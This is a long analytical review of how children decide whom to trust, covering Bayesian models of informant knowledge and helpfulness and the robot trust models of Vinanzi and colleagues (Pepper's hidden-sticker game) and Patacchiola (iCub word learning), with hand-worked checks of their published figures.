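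A model with adjustable parameters can fit one data set by chance, so the researchers cross-validated it by fitting the priors to one experiment and testing them on the other. Fitting to the accuracy experiment alone gave priors of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.7 for knowledge, with an overall correlation of 0.72. Fitting to the majority experiment alone gave 0.5 for both, with a correlation of 0.63. These results show that the model's performance did not depend on one exact pair of priors, and that a difference as small as that between 0.5 and 0.6 means little.

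For the other two experiments, the researchers set the priors by hand. They gave the familiar teacher 0.95 for both knowledge and helpfulness. They gave the liar 0.9 for knowledge, because the puppet had looked under both cups, and 0.1 for helpfulness. With these priors, the simplified two-box rules give an 86% chance that the candy is under the cup the puppet didn't recommend, and four-year-olds chose that cup about 77% of the time. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the priors already assumed that the child believed the warning. It does show that choosing the other cup is sensible for a child who believes it. Before the warning, the same rules give only a 59% chance that the puppet is right, yet the children followed its advice every time.

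For three-year-olds, the best prior for helpfulness was 0.9. The full model also gives each prior a strength, which determines how much evidence it takes to change the learner's view of a particular person. The strength was 3 for three-year-olds and 1 for four-year-olds. Shafto and colleagues conclude that younger children expect people to be helpful and hold on to that expectation more firmly. But they raised the strength to 3 themselves, and they kept the prior for knowledge fixed at the older children's value, so their fit could not have revealed a change in how children think about knowledge.

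Shafto and colleagues also acknowledge that three-year-olds may not have understood the word "liar". To support their own explanation, they cite an experiment by Corriveau, Meints and Harris in which four-year-olds preferred an accurate speaker to one who merely drew attention to objects, while three-year-olds did not distinguish between them. A child who already assumes that everybody is helpful learns little about a speaker from hearing them name a ball correctly.

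The model also explains why children side with a majority. In Eaves and Shafto's example, three people guessing among three objects will all point to the same one 1 time in 9, and will agree on four trials in a row only 1 time in 6,561. These odds hold only if the informants are independent, and *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* notes that it is unclear whether young children notice when informants depend on each other.

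### The same model on eleven studies

Eaves and Shafto applied the model to 24 conditions from 11 studies, with participants ranging from eight-month-old infants to adults. Expectations about helpfulness changed clearly with age, but expectations about knowledge did not. In earlier work on three experiments, a version of the model with knowledge alone fit three-year-olds better than the full version did, while the full version fit four-year-olds better. Both findings suggest that the important change around age four concerns intent.

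However, they fitted four numbers separately to each condition, and some of the results are hard to believe. One of the best-fitting sets for a group of five-year-olds gives a prior of 0.06 for knowledge and 0.00 for helpfulness, which would mean the children expected almost everyone to be ignorant and nobody to be helpful. In the game where an adult repeatedly indicated an empty container, one of the best sets for three-year-olds has a helpfulness prior of 1.00 with a strength of 8.1 when she pointed, and one has 0.95 with a strength of 1.4 when she placed a marker. A child's expectations about people in general should not depend on how an adult indicates a container. It seems more likely that young children are especially ready to follow pointing, which the model can represent only as trust in the person who points.

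The model also treats informants as deceivers if they always misname familiar objects, since an ignorant person would sometimes be right by chance. Pasquini and colleagues doubted that children take such mistakes for lies. If that doubt was correct, the model predicts the children's choices but gives the wrong reason for them.

Eaves and Shafto left out experiments on accent, gender and attractiveness because the model has no way to represent them. Simpler accounts explain these findings most easily, so the model's broad fit does little to show which kind of account is better. They included one result that they expected the model to miss. Three adults each said they would crush a cookie with a mass of soft, fuzzy balls rather than a hard plastic tool. Asian American children went along with the group more than Caucasian American children did, and the model could not reproduce this difference.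 Eaves and Shafto attribute it to a wish not to seem deviant. If every failure could be explained as "social", no evidence could count against the model, but an experiment by Corriveau and Harris supports the explanation here. Children agreed with a group that the shorter of two lines was the longer, but then used the line that was actually longer to build a bridge for a toy bunny.

### Paying more attention to the better speaker

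The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed an explanation that requires no reasoning about minds. If one speaker calls a ball a ball and another calls it a shoe, the second speaker's word surprises the child because it doesn't match what the child sees. The child comes to pay more attention to the first speaker and therefore learns more of her new words.

Infants provide the best evidence for this kind of process. *The development of social learning* describes an experiment in which eight-month-olds saw one face that always looked toward the box where an animal would appear, and another that looked toward the correct box on one trial in four. The infants looked longer at the places the reliable face indicated, and few people would suggest that they did this by judging whether the other face was ignorant or deceitful.

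A simple formula can produce such learning. *Trusting Wisely?*, a study of how children adapt to trustworthy and untrustworthy partners, describes models in which each experience moves an expectation part of the way toward what happened:

new expectation = old expectation + λ × (outcome − old expectation)

The learning rate λ determines how far each answer moves the child's expectation that a speaker will be right. Suppose that expectation starts at 0.6 and λ is 0.3. The expectation rises to 0.90 after four right answers, or falls to 0.14 after four wrong ones. A child who had only these two numbers would prefer the accurate speaker. In a game with two boxes, she could even learn to search the box that a tricker does not point to, without knowing what a trick is.

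Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested Heyes's explanation by reversing the usual order of events. Two women on a screen each claimed that a different object was the "Mido". The 42 five-year-olds then heard one woman name familiar objects correctly and the other name them incorrectly. Differences in attention could not have affected what the children learned about the Mido, because they had no reason yet to attend to either woman more. Still, 29 children chose the reliable woman's object, eight chose the other, and five chose both or neither. In a second test, without the women on the screen, 31 chose the reliable woman's object.

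When the experimenter asked for a reason, 17 children mentioned how well the women had named things, and 16 of those had chosen the reliable woman's object. The other 25 children split almost evenly, with 13 choosing her object. The evidence for deliberate reasoning therefore comes from fewer than half the children. The second test adds less evidence than it seems to, because every child who picked one object in both tests picked the same one, and may have just repeated the first answer.

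Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, used the normal order and tracked children's eyes. Two women called different objects a "toma". Asked for the toma, 26 of 36 five-year-olds chose the object named by the woman who had been right before. Asked for a "blicket", a word they had never heard, 25 chose the other object, as if it still had no name. Yet the children had looked no longer at the reliable woman than at the other while each taught the word, and how long they looked at her did not predict their choices. Looking time is only a rough measure of attention, but the explanation depends on some difference in attention, and neither group of researchers found one.

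Two-year-olds in the same study did no better than chance, even after the researchers doubled the number of times the children heard the word. When the two women taught different words for different objects, so that there was no conflict, the two-year-olds looked at the right object whichever woman had named it. They could apparently learn the words but not choose between the speakers. This is a problem for Heyes's explanation, because if the kind of tracking that infants show at eight months were enough, two-year-olds should have been able to choose too.

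In some experiments, toddlers did learn less from a speaker who had misnamed things. Schmid and colleagues point out that these toddlers usually met only one speaker, and that hearing an adult call everything by the wrong name is bizarre. In some of these studies, 18-month-olds who met such a speaker were also worse at finding objects whose names they already knew, so they may have been confused rather than distrustful.

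### A good impression of the speaker

The experiments by Schütte and Schmid do not rule out another simple explanation. A child might form a good impression of the woman who names things correctly, without working out what she knows or wants, and then prefer whatever belongs to her, including a word she taught earlier.

Children's less sensible choices support the view that they follow simpler cues. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Development of Selective Trust*, review experiments in which three- to five-year-olds expected nice people to be knowledgeable and preferred to learn words from a strong person rather than a weak one. The knowledge-and-intent model does not include physical strength. According to *Development of strategic social information seeking*, preferences for a speaker's accent or gender are also unlikely to require explicit reasoning.

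But the same review also describes children using much better judgment. When they met one person good at naming toys and another good at fixing them, they went to the first for a name and the second for a repair. Hermes and colleagues therefore propose that children have two kinds of process. A fast, automatic process supplies two rules of thumb, which are to trust what people say and, if people disagree, to trust the better informant. A slow, deliberate process works out who is good at what, but only when the child has the knowledge and mental resources, and mostly when the rules of thumb give no clear answer.

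In an experiment by the same group, each child did two tasks. In one, the two people differed in a single ability, such as one being strong and the other weak. The children chose the better person for everything, so they also chose the strong person for questions about words. In the other task, one person was strong and the other knowledgeable, and neither was better overall. Children chose the strong one for lifting and the knowledgeable one for names, provided they could say who was strong and who was smart. Older children and those with better executive function (the ability to control attention and hold back a first response) did better on this second task. On the first task, they still chose the better person for everything, so careful reasoning had not simply replaced this rule of thumb.

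The first task may be a weaker test of irrationality than it seems. The child had to choose someone, and nothing she had seen suggested that the weak person knew more words. If she thought that abilities tend to go together even slightly, the strong person was the better guess. The second task is more convincing because children could not have made those choices from a single impression of each person, though they could have made them by keeping a separate score for each skill, without thinking about beliefs or intentions.

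A theory with two processes can explain both clever and foolish choices after the fact, so it needs predictions about when each will occur. Hermes and colleagues predict that adults who are rushed or busy with another task will use the same rules of thumb as young children. The experiment with the overconfident witness fits this prediction, since adults doing another task judged the witnesses much as five- and six-year-olds did. The researchers acknowledge that they still need a more precise way to distinguish the two processes.

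### Trusting a person to keep her word

All these accounts treat trust as a prediction, whether the child calculates it or feels it. Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, argue that some trust is a response to a person. Someone who promises to come back is asking the child to take her at her word, and the child may do so without estimating how often such people return.

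In one study of 75 three- and four-year-olds, an experimenter promised one group better art supplies and brought them. She promised a second group the same but came back with nothing. She told a third group that she was keeping the best supplies for herself, then brought the children other supplies. Each child could then eat one marshmallow or wait up to 15 minutes for the experimenter to fetch a second. In the first group, 18 of 25 waited the full time, compared with 10 in the second and 7 in the third. Children in the first group were also more likely to give her the larger share of some paper coins. But when she and a stranger disagreed on video about where objects were, children in all three groups sided with each of them about equally often.

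Pesch and Koenig think a purely evidence-based account has trouble explaining this result, because the experimenter had made false claims or shown ill will, and the children took that into account in one kind of decision but not the other. Their argument works against a model with one general measure of helpfulness, which would predict that children also trust the selfish woman's advice less. It is weaker against evidence-based accounts in general. Children have little reason to wait for a second marshmallow from a woman who breaks promises, but she may know as well as anybody where a key is. The children's ratings of how much they liked people also did not differ reliably between the groups, so her behavior may have been too mild to make them doubt everything she said.

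### What each account explains

The table sets the three simplest accounts against findings that separate them.

| Finding | Attention to the accurate speaker | General good impression | Knowledge and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants follow a face that predicts events | Yes | Possibly | Yes, but needs more than the task requires |
| Children use a speaker's record to judge what she said earlier | No | Yes | Yes |
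| Children prefer strong or attractive speakers | Not directly | Yes | No |
| Children excuse a puppet that could not perceive the answer | No | No | Yes, with a variable for what it perceived |
| Children reverse the advice of a puppet they know only as a liar | No | No | Yes |
| Broken promises reduce waiting but not learning | No | No | Only with separate kinds of helpfulness |

Because a dual-process account can draw on the last two columns, it is the best description of preschoolers so far, but also the hardest to refute. The excused puppet is the strongest evidence that children consider what an informant knows. The evidence that they consider intent is weaker, because a child who hears that a puppet always tells lies may conclude that its statements are false without thinking about its intent. Pesch and Koenig report that in Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman's later experiment on intentions,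 five- and six-year-olds relied more on the results of the advice than on intent when deciding whom to learn from.

### If the simpler account is right

A designer who accepted the simpler account could have the robot keep one score for each person and adjust it after every answer. This would take little computation and reproduce most of what children do in the naming experiments. With a separate score for each topic, the robot could also ask one person about food and another about tools. But it would lower the father's score as much for his honest error about the passport as for a lie.

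The simpler account would also change what a robot's success in these games proves. Vinanzi and colleagues gave their robot a mature and an immature theory of mind to stand for older and younger children. If children pass the sticker game by keeping a running score, the success of a robot that uses a model of beliefs does not show that it needs one. To show that, its designers would have to add a test that a running score fails, such as one in which an informant makes mistakes while blindfolded and then takes the blindfold off. On Shafto and colleagues' account, younger children might not lack any ability that older children have, and a designer could make the robot behave like a younger child just by raising its prior probability that informants are helpful.

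A designer doesn't have to copy children. Rules of thumb may serve a four-year-old well because most adults around her mean well and know more than she does, but a robot may deal with visitors who gain from misleading it. The fitted priors don't measure how often that will happen, because they describe what children seem to expect in games with puppets and strangers. With a prior of 0.9 for helpfulness, the robot in the two-box example would mistake a liar for an ignorant person until the third wrong answer.

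## The first robot model, built on a game with helpers and trickers

The robot that Vinanzi and colleagues tested with the hidden-sticker game goes back to a model by Butterfield, Jenkins and colleagues (2009). In *Modeling aspects of theory of mind with Markov random fields*, they represented agents who influence one another as a network of linked variables and assumed that the agents do not deceive each other. Under that assumption, informants always indicate what they believe, so a learner only has to work out how much an informant knows. A tricker violates the assumption by knowing where the sticker is and pointing to the other box.

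In *A developmental Bayesian model of trust in artificial cognitive systems*, Patacchiola and Cangelosi (2016) built a small network with separate variables for what an informant believes and what the informant does. They tested it in a computer simulation of the game that Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman had designed for preschoolers. They then worked with Vinanzi to put the network into Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank, and to add a memory that lets the robot form a first impression of people it has never met.

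### Four variables and three links

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and the links between them, with a table of probabilities for each variable. This one has four variables: the informant's belief about where the sticker is, the informant's action (the place they indicate), the robot's own belief, and the robot's action (the place it searches). Each has two possible values, left and right.

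In the robot's network, the informant's belief influences the informant's action, and the robot's action depends on both the informant's action and the robot's own belief. The robot keeps a separate network for each person it knows. These networks have the same links but different probabilities, which the robot learns from its history with each person.

Vinanzi and colleagues meant the variable for the informant's belief to let the robot tell a trick from an innocent mistake.

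### Six episodes, a decision and a prediction

In the experiment, Pepper stands at a table with a printed mat that marks two positions. The informants take turns sitting opposite, each instructed to act as either a helper or a tricker.

During familiarization, the robot first takes pictures of the informant's face so that it can recognize them later. The informant puts the sticker in one of two positions, and the robot asks where to look. It looks there, checks whether it has found the sticker, and stores the episode. They repeat this six times, with the sticker on each side three times. The robot learns about a tricker by following their misleading suggestions, whereas the children had only watched videos.

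In the second phase, the robot decides where to search. It recognizes the informant, calls up that person's network, hears a suggestion and calculates which position is better. It then looks there and comments on the result. Vinanzi and colleagues had it say "I was right not to trust you" after a tricker's advice.

The third phase, belief estimation, corresponds to the questions the psychologists asked children about the informants. This time the robot can see the sticker, and it has to predict where the informant thinks the sticker is and which position the informant would indicate.

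The robot's mature and immature settings differ only in what it records after a misleading suggestion. In the mature setting, it records that the informant believed the opposite of what they indicated, and in the immature setting, that they believed what they indicated.

### Working the published figures by hand

The network learns by counting how often each combination of values has occurred. Starting every count at one instead of zero reproduces the published figures exactly. A combination the robot has never seen then has a probability of 1/2, whereas the raw counts would give zero divided by zero.

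Take a helper who has indicated the left three times, with the sticker on the left each time. For the case in which the sticker is on the left and the helper indicates the left, the probability that the left is the place to search is:

(3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8

The robot has never seen the helper indicate the left with the sticker on the right, so the figure for that case stays at 0.5. In the decision phase, the robot hears "left" without knowing where the sticker is. It gives each position a probability of 0.5 and averages the two cases:

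0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

This is more than half, so the robot searches the left.

A tricker has indicated the left three times after putting the sticker on the right each time. For cases where the sticker is on the right and the tricker indicates the left, the robot estimates the probability that it should search the left as (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 0.2. The robot has never seen this person indicate the left when the sticker was there, so the probability for that case is 0.5. The average of the two probabilities is 0.35, so the robot searches the right.

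For these calculations to work, the robot has to store the search that would have found the sticker rather than the search it made. It always followed the suggestion during familiarization, so it would have learned to follow everybody if it had stored its actual searches.

The belief-estimation figures come from the same counts. Suppose the robot sees the sticker on the left. For a helper, "left" fits this situation with a probability of 0.8, and "right", which the helper has never said then, fits with 0.5. The probability that the helper would indicate the left is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62. For a tricker the two numbers are swapped, which gives 0.38.

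The robot infers what the informant believes from what they would indicate. It assigns a probability of 0.8 that a helper believes what they indicate, and 0.2 that a tricker does. The probability that the tricker believes "left" is 0.38 × 0.2 + 0.62 × 0.8, or 0.57. The calculation for the helper also gives 0.57. The robot estimates that both know where the sticker is, but that only the helper would indicate the correct location.

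The table gives the figures that Vinanzi and colleagues published for both settings.

| Probability | Mature, helper | Mature, tricker | Immature, helper | Immature, tricker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hears "left": the left is the place to search | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Robot hears "left": the informant believes "left" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Robot sees the sticker on the left: the informant believes "left" | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
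| Robot sees the sticker on the left: the informant would indicate "left" | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The text accompanying these figures reverses one inequality. Vinanzi and colleagues write that the mature robot assigns a higher probability to the tricker believing the sticker is on the right, but their table gives 0.57 for the left. Patacchiola and Cangelosi had stated it correctly in 2016. The reversal is presumably a slip, but it is confusing because a person who believes "right" and indicates "right" is honestly mistaken, whereas the tricker indicates something they don't believe.

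### Why 0.65 is not a measure of reliability

A value of 0.65 seems too low for a person who gave six correct answers out of six. A robot that simply counted this person's right and wrong answers, also starting each count at one, would get (6 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 0.88.

More evidence doesn't close the gap. With endless honest episodes, the 0.8 in the helper's sum rises toward 1, but the 0.5 for the case that never happens remains, so the average cannot go above 0.75. For a tricker, it cannot go below 0.25. These limits exist because the network has no link between the informant's suggestion and the robot's belief about the sticker, so the robot keeps giving half the weight to the possibility that a perfect helper has just pointed to the wrong place.

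The figure is even stranger for somebody who is usually right, as most people are. Suppose a person has given 100 suggestions, half of them "left", and 90% of each kind were correct. When the person says "left" and the sticker is there, the figure is (45 + 1) / (45 + 2), or 0.98. When the person says "left" and the sticker is not there, it is (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 0.14. The average is 0.56. After 1,000 suggestions with the same accuracy, it falls to 0.51. As the counts grow, the network learns that the right place to search is wherever the sticker is, whatever this person says, which doesn't help a robot that can't see the sticker.

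None of this affects the robot's choices in the game, which depend only on whether the average is above or below one half. The average stays above one half as long as the person has been right more often than wrong. But a designer could not use these figures to compare people, because someone with six correct suggestions would score 0.65 and outrank someone with 900 correct out of 1,000.

### The informant's belief has no effect on the choice

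Theory of mind also plays a smaller part in the network than its designers suggest. The network links the informant's belief to the robot's action only through the informant's suggestion. Once the robot has heard the suggestion, it would search in the same place even if the belief variable were removed.

Vinanzi and colleagues attribute the immature robot's failure to a wrong record of the tricker's belief, but changing that record alone would leave the decision at 0.35, and the robot would still recognize the deception. The published 0.65 requires some other difference in the stored episodes. Hand calculation reproduces the whole column if the immature robot stores a tricker's episodes exactly as it stores a helper's, in effect recording that the sticker was where the tricker indicated even though it searched there and found nothing.

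The mature setting has a different weakness: it treats every wrong suggestion as a deception, recording that the informant believed the opposite of what they indicated. This is safe in the game, where the informant has just put the sticker down and must know where it is. But after the father's honest mistake about the passport, the mature robot would wrongly record that he believed it was in the suitcase and sent the robot upstairs anyway. The immature robot would happen to be right, because it would record that he believed what he said.

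The network can represent an honest mistake as a false belief followed by a sincere suggestion. But the robot cannot tell when one has occurred, and none occurs in the experiment. To recognize one, it would need information about what the informant had been able to see, which the children had when they excused the puppet in the tunnel game.

### A first impression of strangers

A robot that learns from counts has no data about a new person. Vinanzi and colleagues wanted its expectations of that person to depend on how other people had treated it. They based this on the psychologist Erik Erikson's view that infants up to the age of two learn to trust or mistrust the world depending on the care they receive.

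When the robot meets a stranger, it builds a network for that person from its memories of other people. The researchers wanted memories to fade with time and surprises to last longer than ordinary events. They therefore give each stored episode an importance value:

importance = |information in the episode − average information in that person's episodes| / (age of the memory + 1)

Information here is a measure of surprise. An episode with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a rare episode carries more than a common one. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts.

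The importance value determines how many copies of the episode go into the pool from which the robot draws. The robot forgets the episode if the value is 0.005 or below. Otherwise, it keeps one copy for values up to 0.3, two for values up to 0.6, and three for higher values. The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing how the values were distributed when the robot dealt with five informants, who were helpful 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the time.

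For example, suppose a person has been honest in nine episodes and played a trick in one. If the probability of each kind of episode is its share of that person's record, the trick carries 3.32 bits, an honest episode carries 0.15 bits, and the average over the ten episodes is 0.47 bits. The trick differs from that average by 2.85 bits, and an honest episode differs by 0.32 bits.

| Age of the memory, in time steps | Importance of the trick | Copies | Importance of an honest episode | Copies |
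|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 2 | 0.053 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 1 | 0.003 | 0 |

After 100 steps, the robot would have forgotten everything about this person except the one betrayal. The researchers wanted betrayals to be memorable, but here the robot ends up treating a mostly honest person as evidence that people lie. Likewise, it would eventually remember nothing about a habitual liar except the one time they told the truth.

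The exact times are only illustrative, since the paper does not specify how the program estimates an episode's probability. If it used these simple shares, a perfectly consistent helper would never surprise the robot, so the helper's episodes would all have an importance of zero and disappear at once. But in the simulation described below, the robot did remember such helpers. Still, any version of the formula that makes rare events more important will also make them outlast common ones.

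The robot draws five episodes at random from the pool and adds a mirror image of each. For example, if it draws an episode in which someone gave correct advice with the sticker on the left, it adds one with correct advice and the sticker on the right. The mirror images keep the robot from expecting strangers to be honest about only one side of the table. The ten episodes serve as an imaginary history with the newcomer.

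According to Vinanzi and colleagues, ten episodes is a compromise between too few, which would make a network gullible, and too many, which would make it too resistant to change. They also point out that the networks' average entropy (a measure of their uncertainty) had a local minimum at ten. This is a weak reason, because the averages they plotted for the different sample sizes all lay between about 1.92 and 1.94.

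### Robots raised by helpers and by trickers

The researchers tested this memory in a simulation with the mature setting. A simulated robot became familiar with a set of eight informants, and the sets ranged from all helpers to all trickers. The robot then built 100 networks for imaginary newcomers, and the researchers wiped its memory before the next set.

Vinanzi and colleagues scored each network with a trust factor from −1 for a complete tricker to +1 for a complete helper. At zero, the robot neither trusts nor distrusts the newcomer and chooses at random. The table shows the averages they report.

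| Informants the robot had known | Average trust in a newcomer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 helpers | 0.526 | 0 |
| 6 helpers, 2 trickers | 0.191 | 0.227 |
| 4 helpers, 4 trickers | −0.007 | 0.191 |
| 2 helpers, 6 trickers | −0.24 | 0.188 |
| 8 trickers | −0.526 | 0 |

Readers can check the first row by hand. A robot that has known only helpers can draw only honest episodes, so the standard deviation is zero. Five honest episodes on each side give (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 0.857, compared with 0.8 for three. The probability that the newcomer will give correct advice is then 0.857 / (0.857 + 0.5), or 0.632. On the researchers' scale, a probability of 0.25 is −1 and 0.75 is +1, so 0.632 becomes 0.526.

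However, 0.25 and 0.75 are the limits of the figure the robot uses to decide where to search. The prediction of what an informant will indicate has narrower limits. As honest episodes accumulate, it approaches 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, so by this arithmetic even a perfect helper could not score above 0.67 on a scale that is supposed to reach 1. The error doesn't change which informants get positive or negative scores.

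If the robot has known both helpers and trickers, whether it trusts a newcomer depends partly on chance. The score is positive, and the robot trusts the newcomer, if at least three of the five drawn episodes are honest. Suppose the robot has known six helpers and two trickers, and every episode is equally likely to be drawn. About one draw in ten would contain three or more tricks, and the robot would then distrust the newcomer despite having known mostly helpers.

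When the robot in this model distrusts a person, it goes beyond caution and searches the place that the person did not indicate. Suppose the children of a household like to send the robot to the wrong room, and a paramedic arrives and says that the patient's inhaler is upstairs. A robot with a negative first impression would look downstairs. If a real episode counts as much as an imaginary one, a robot that has known only trickers would need six correct "upstairs" answers from the paramedic before it went upstairs on the seventh. The 2-year-olds and 3-year-olds who follow bad advice would avoid this mistake, because they would also follow an honest stranger's advice.

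The idea behind the memory is still reasonable. A robot that takes its starting estimate from experience will do well if newcomers resemble the people it already knows, and badly if they don't. For example, a swindler who visits an honest family would benefit from the family's good record.

Vinanzi and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that the simulated robot's behavior "mimics exactly" the stage Erikson described. Erikson's theory is about whether caregivers meet an infant's needs, while the simulation is about advice on where a sticker is. The researchers also did not compare the robot's scores with any measurements of infants.

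### Whether the robot reproduced the children's results

Vinanzi and colleagues also conclude that their robot achieved the same results as the children in the original experiment. The mature robot accepted the helper's advice and rejected the tricker's, as 5-year-olds tended to do. The immature robot accepted both, as 3-year-olds did.

But the researchers built in the difference between the two robots. They made the immature robot store a tricker's episodes incorrectly, which made its records of helpers and trickers identical, so no learner could use them to tell a helper from a tricker. A robot that kept only a running score for each person would also pass with the mature records and fail with the immature ones, so the result is not evidence that children use a model of other people's beliefs.

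The immature setting also makes the robot more gullible than real young children. It counts every trick as an honest answer, so the robot trusts a tricker more after each one, with the decision figure rising from 0.65 toward 0.75, and never learns to distrust the tricker. Real 3-year-olds do learn from some misleading signals, such as the arrow on the wrong cup, and Shafto and colleagues' model allows for this.

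The two settings also leave out the 4-year-olds, who could tell the helper from the tricker but did not act on the difference. Vinanzi and colleagues say the settings represent children under and over five, which groups the 4-year-olds with the 3-year-olds. But the immature robot, unlike the 4-year-olds, cannot tell the informants apart in either phase.

A third setting would not easily solve this. The network uses the same counts to choose where to search and to predict what an informant will say, so if those counts distinguish a tricker from a helper in one phase, they also do so in the other. To behave like a 4-year-old, the robot would need another process that stops it from using what it has learned when it makes a decision. The 4-year-olds' behavior would have been the most informative part of the experiment to model, since a model of it might have explained what changes between the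 ages of four and five.

The comparison with the older children is also loose. On average, 5-year-olds prefer the helper's advice, but some choose badly. The robot always searches the more probable position, so its success rate is 100% whether that probability is 0.65 or 0.51. The robot matches the direction of the children's preference, but the researchers did not try to match its strength.

The experiment also does not include a sample of human participants whose behavior the researchers analyze. People sat at the table and played helpers and trickers, but they were following instructions, and the published results are the probabilities for one helper and one tricker. More players would not have made the results stronger, because six consistent episodes always produce the same counts and therefore the same probabilities. The only things that could vary were whether Pepper recognized the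 person's face, understood the suggestion and detected the sticker.

The researchers' stated aim was narrower than their conclusion: to build a system that could take the children's test and "obtain the same results as either an under or over 5-year-old child". They acknowledge that psychologists still debate how trust develops in childhood, and they don't propose how a robot or a child would get from one setting to the other. The model succeeds as a way to build a robot that does well against a consistent tricker, but it doesn't explain how children come to do so, because it assumes the change that needs explaining.

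### Testing a trust model on a physical robot

Using Pepper showed that the parts work together. The robot had to find a face, match it to a stored network, process a spoken suggestion, turn its head and detect a sticker, and an error at any stage could have spoiled the record for that person. A simulation like the one Patacchiola and Cangelosi ran in 2016 avoids these problems.

Such tests are still fairly rare. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that describe a mathematical model of trust for robots and test it in an experiment. In 55 of them, the researchers tested their model only in simulation, and in just five, humanoid robots judged the trustworthiness of others.

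About a quarter of the papers in the review measure how well a model works by the trust score that the model itself computes. The trust factor in the simulation with eight informants is one such score. It shows that the memory works as its designers intended, but not that the first impressions it produces are accurate, because no real newcomer ever advised the simulated robot. A better test would record how often a robot with a given history finds the sticker when actual strangers advise it. Vinanzi and colleagues found no agreement in the field on how to evaluate such models, and only two of the 101 papers compared a model with other researchers' methods.

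The 2019 robot also handles only one informant at a time. Each network contains one person and the robot, and nothing combines the networks. If the father and the daughter had each given six correct answers, his network would give 0.65 for the desk and hers 0.65 for the suitcase, and the robot would have no way to choose between them. Vinanzi and colleagues list the influence of several informants as a possible extension and note that Butterfield and colleagues had already included it in the model where nobody lies.

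## A humanoid robot that learns words from a reliable and an unreliable speaker

In the sticker game, the robot could check each suggestion by looking for the sticker. It can't check a new object's name by looking at the object, because a name such as "mido" is correct only if other people use it. Patacchiola took up this problem later in his thesis. He gave a second model to iCub, a child-sized humanoid research robot, and put the robot through Koenig and Harris's experiment, in which one speaker names things correctly and another doesn't. Patacchiola and Cangelosi later published the model, under the name Thrive, in the journal article *A Developmental Cognitive Architecture for Trust and Theory of Mind in Humanoid Robots* (2022).

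### From a spoken name to an internal cost

The model uses actor-critic learning, a way of learning from rewards by trial and error. One part of the program, the actor, chooses what to do, and another, the critic, estimates how well things usually go in the current situation. The program makes the actor's choice more likely next time if the result is better than the estimate, and less likely if it is worse. It also corrects the estimate.

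A robot that hears a name gets no reward, because nobody tells it whether it was right to believe the speaker. Patacchiola therefore had the program generate its own feedback, which he calls a cost. Each time a speaker names an object, the program goes through six steps:

1. The robot sees the object and hears the name. The image activates one unit in a grid that groups similar colors, and the word activates one unit in a grid of words.
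2. The links from these units determine the probability that the robot accepts the name for this object. The program draws "accept" or "reject" with that probability, and the result is the robot's belief for the moment.
3. The program works out the robot's confidence, which is high if the probability of accepting is near 0 or 1 and low if it is near 0.5. It then draws "confident" or "not confident" accordingly.
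4. If the draw is "confident", the program compares the robot's belief with the speaker's suggestion and updates the speaker's reputation.
5. A small Bayesian network combines the speaker's reputation, the robot's confidence and whether the two agree. It returns a negative, zero or positive cost.
6. A negative cost strengthens the belief from step 2, a positive cost weakens it, and a zero cost leaves it alone.

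The reputation is a simple proportion:

reputation = reliable answers / (reliable answers + unreliable answers)

A "reliable" answer here is one that agreed with the robot's own belief when the robot was confident. A new speaker starts at 0.5.

The table shows how the cost affects the robot's current belief, which may be that the name is right or that it is wrong.

| Speaker | Robot | Speaker agrees | Speaker disagrees |
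|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Confident or not | Belief strengthens | Belief weakens |
| Unreliable | Confident | Belief strengthens | Belief strengthens |
| Unreliable | Not confident | No change | No change |

Patacchiola wrote this table by hand. He assumed that it is costly to hold a belief that a knowledgeable person contradicts.

When a reliable speaker calls a new object a "mido", the robot is at first as likely to reject the name as to accept it. The speaker agrees if the robot accepts the name, which strengthens the acceptance, and disagrees if the robot rejects it, which weakens the rejection. Either way, the robot becomes more likely to accept "mido". When an unreliable speaker calls the same object a "loma", the cost is zero, so the robot learns nothing.

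Reputation and confidence are probabilities, so the cost also depends on chance. In one of Patacchiola's examples, a fairly reliable speaker disagrees with an unsure robot, and the cost has a 75% chance of being positive, a 15% chance of being zero and a 10% chance of being negative. A reputation of 0.75 and a 60% chance that the robot is not confident would give these figures. The cost is positive whenever the speaker counts as reliable (0.75). When the speaker counts as unreliable, the cost is zero if the robot is not confident (0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15) and negative if it is (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10).

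Anyone rebuilding the robot would have to correct two of the printed formulas. The update rule adds the cost to the belief, so a positive cost would strengthen the belief, although the thesis says the robot should minimize the cost. The confidence formula would classify a completely undecided robot as confident at least half the time, and the robot would then judge speakers at random. This second error is probably a misprint, since the formula cannot produce the 60% in the example above.

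The critic has no effect on what the robot learns. The error that adjusts the actor is normally the gap between the result and the critic's estimate. With no reward, Patacchiola reduces this error to the cost alone, so it no longer includes the critic's estimate. One of his hypotheses was that brain areas involved in trust feed into an actor-critic mechanism. He concludes that the results support this hypothesis, but they would have been the same without a critic.

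### Four phases and 25 runs

Children already know words like "ball" when they come to the laboratory, but the robot started with none. Patacchiola therefore added a first phase of object learning, in which an experimenter acting as a caregiver taught the robot to name a ball, a cup, a book, a shoe, a dog and a chair. He preset the caregiver's reputation at 99%. The robot recognized objects by color, so it was in effect learning that blue things are balls and green things are cups.

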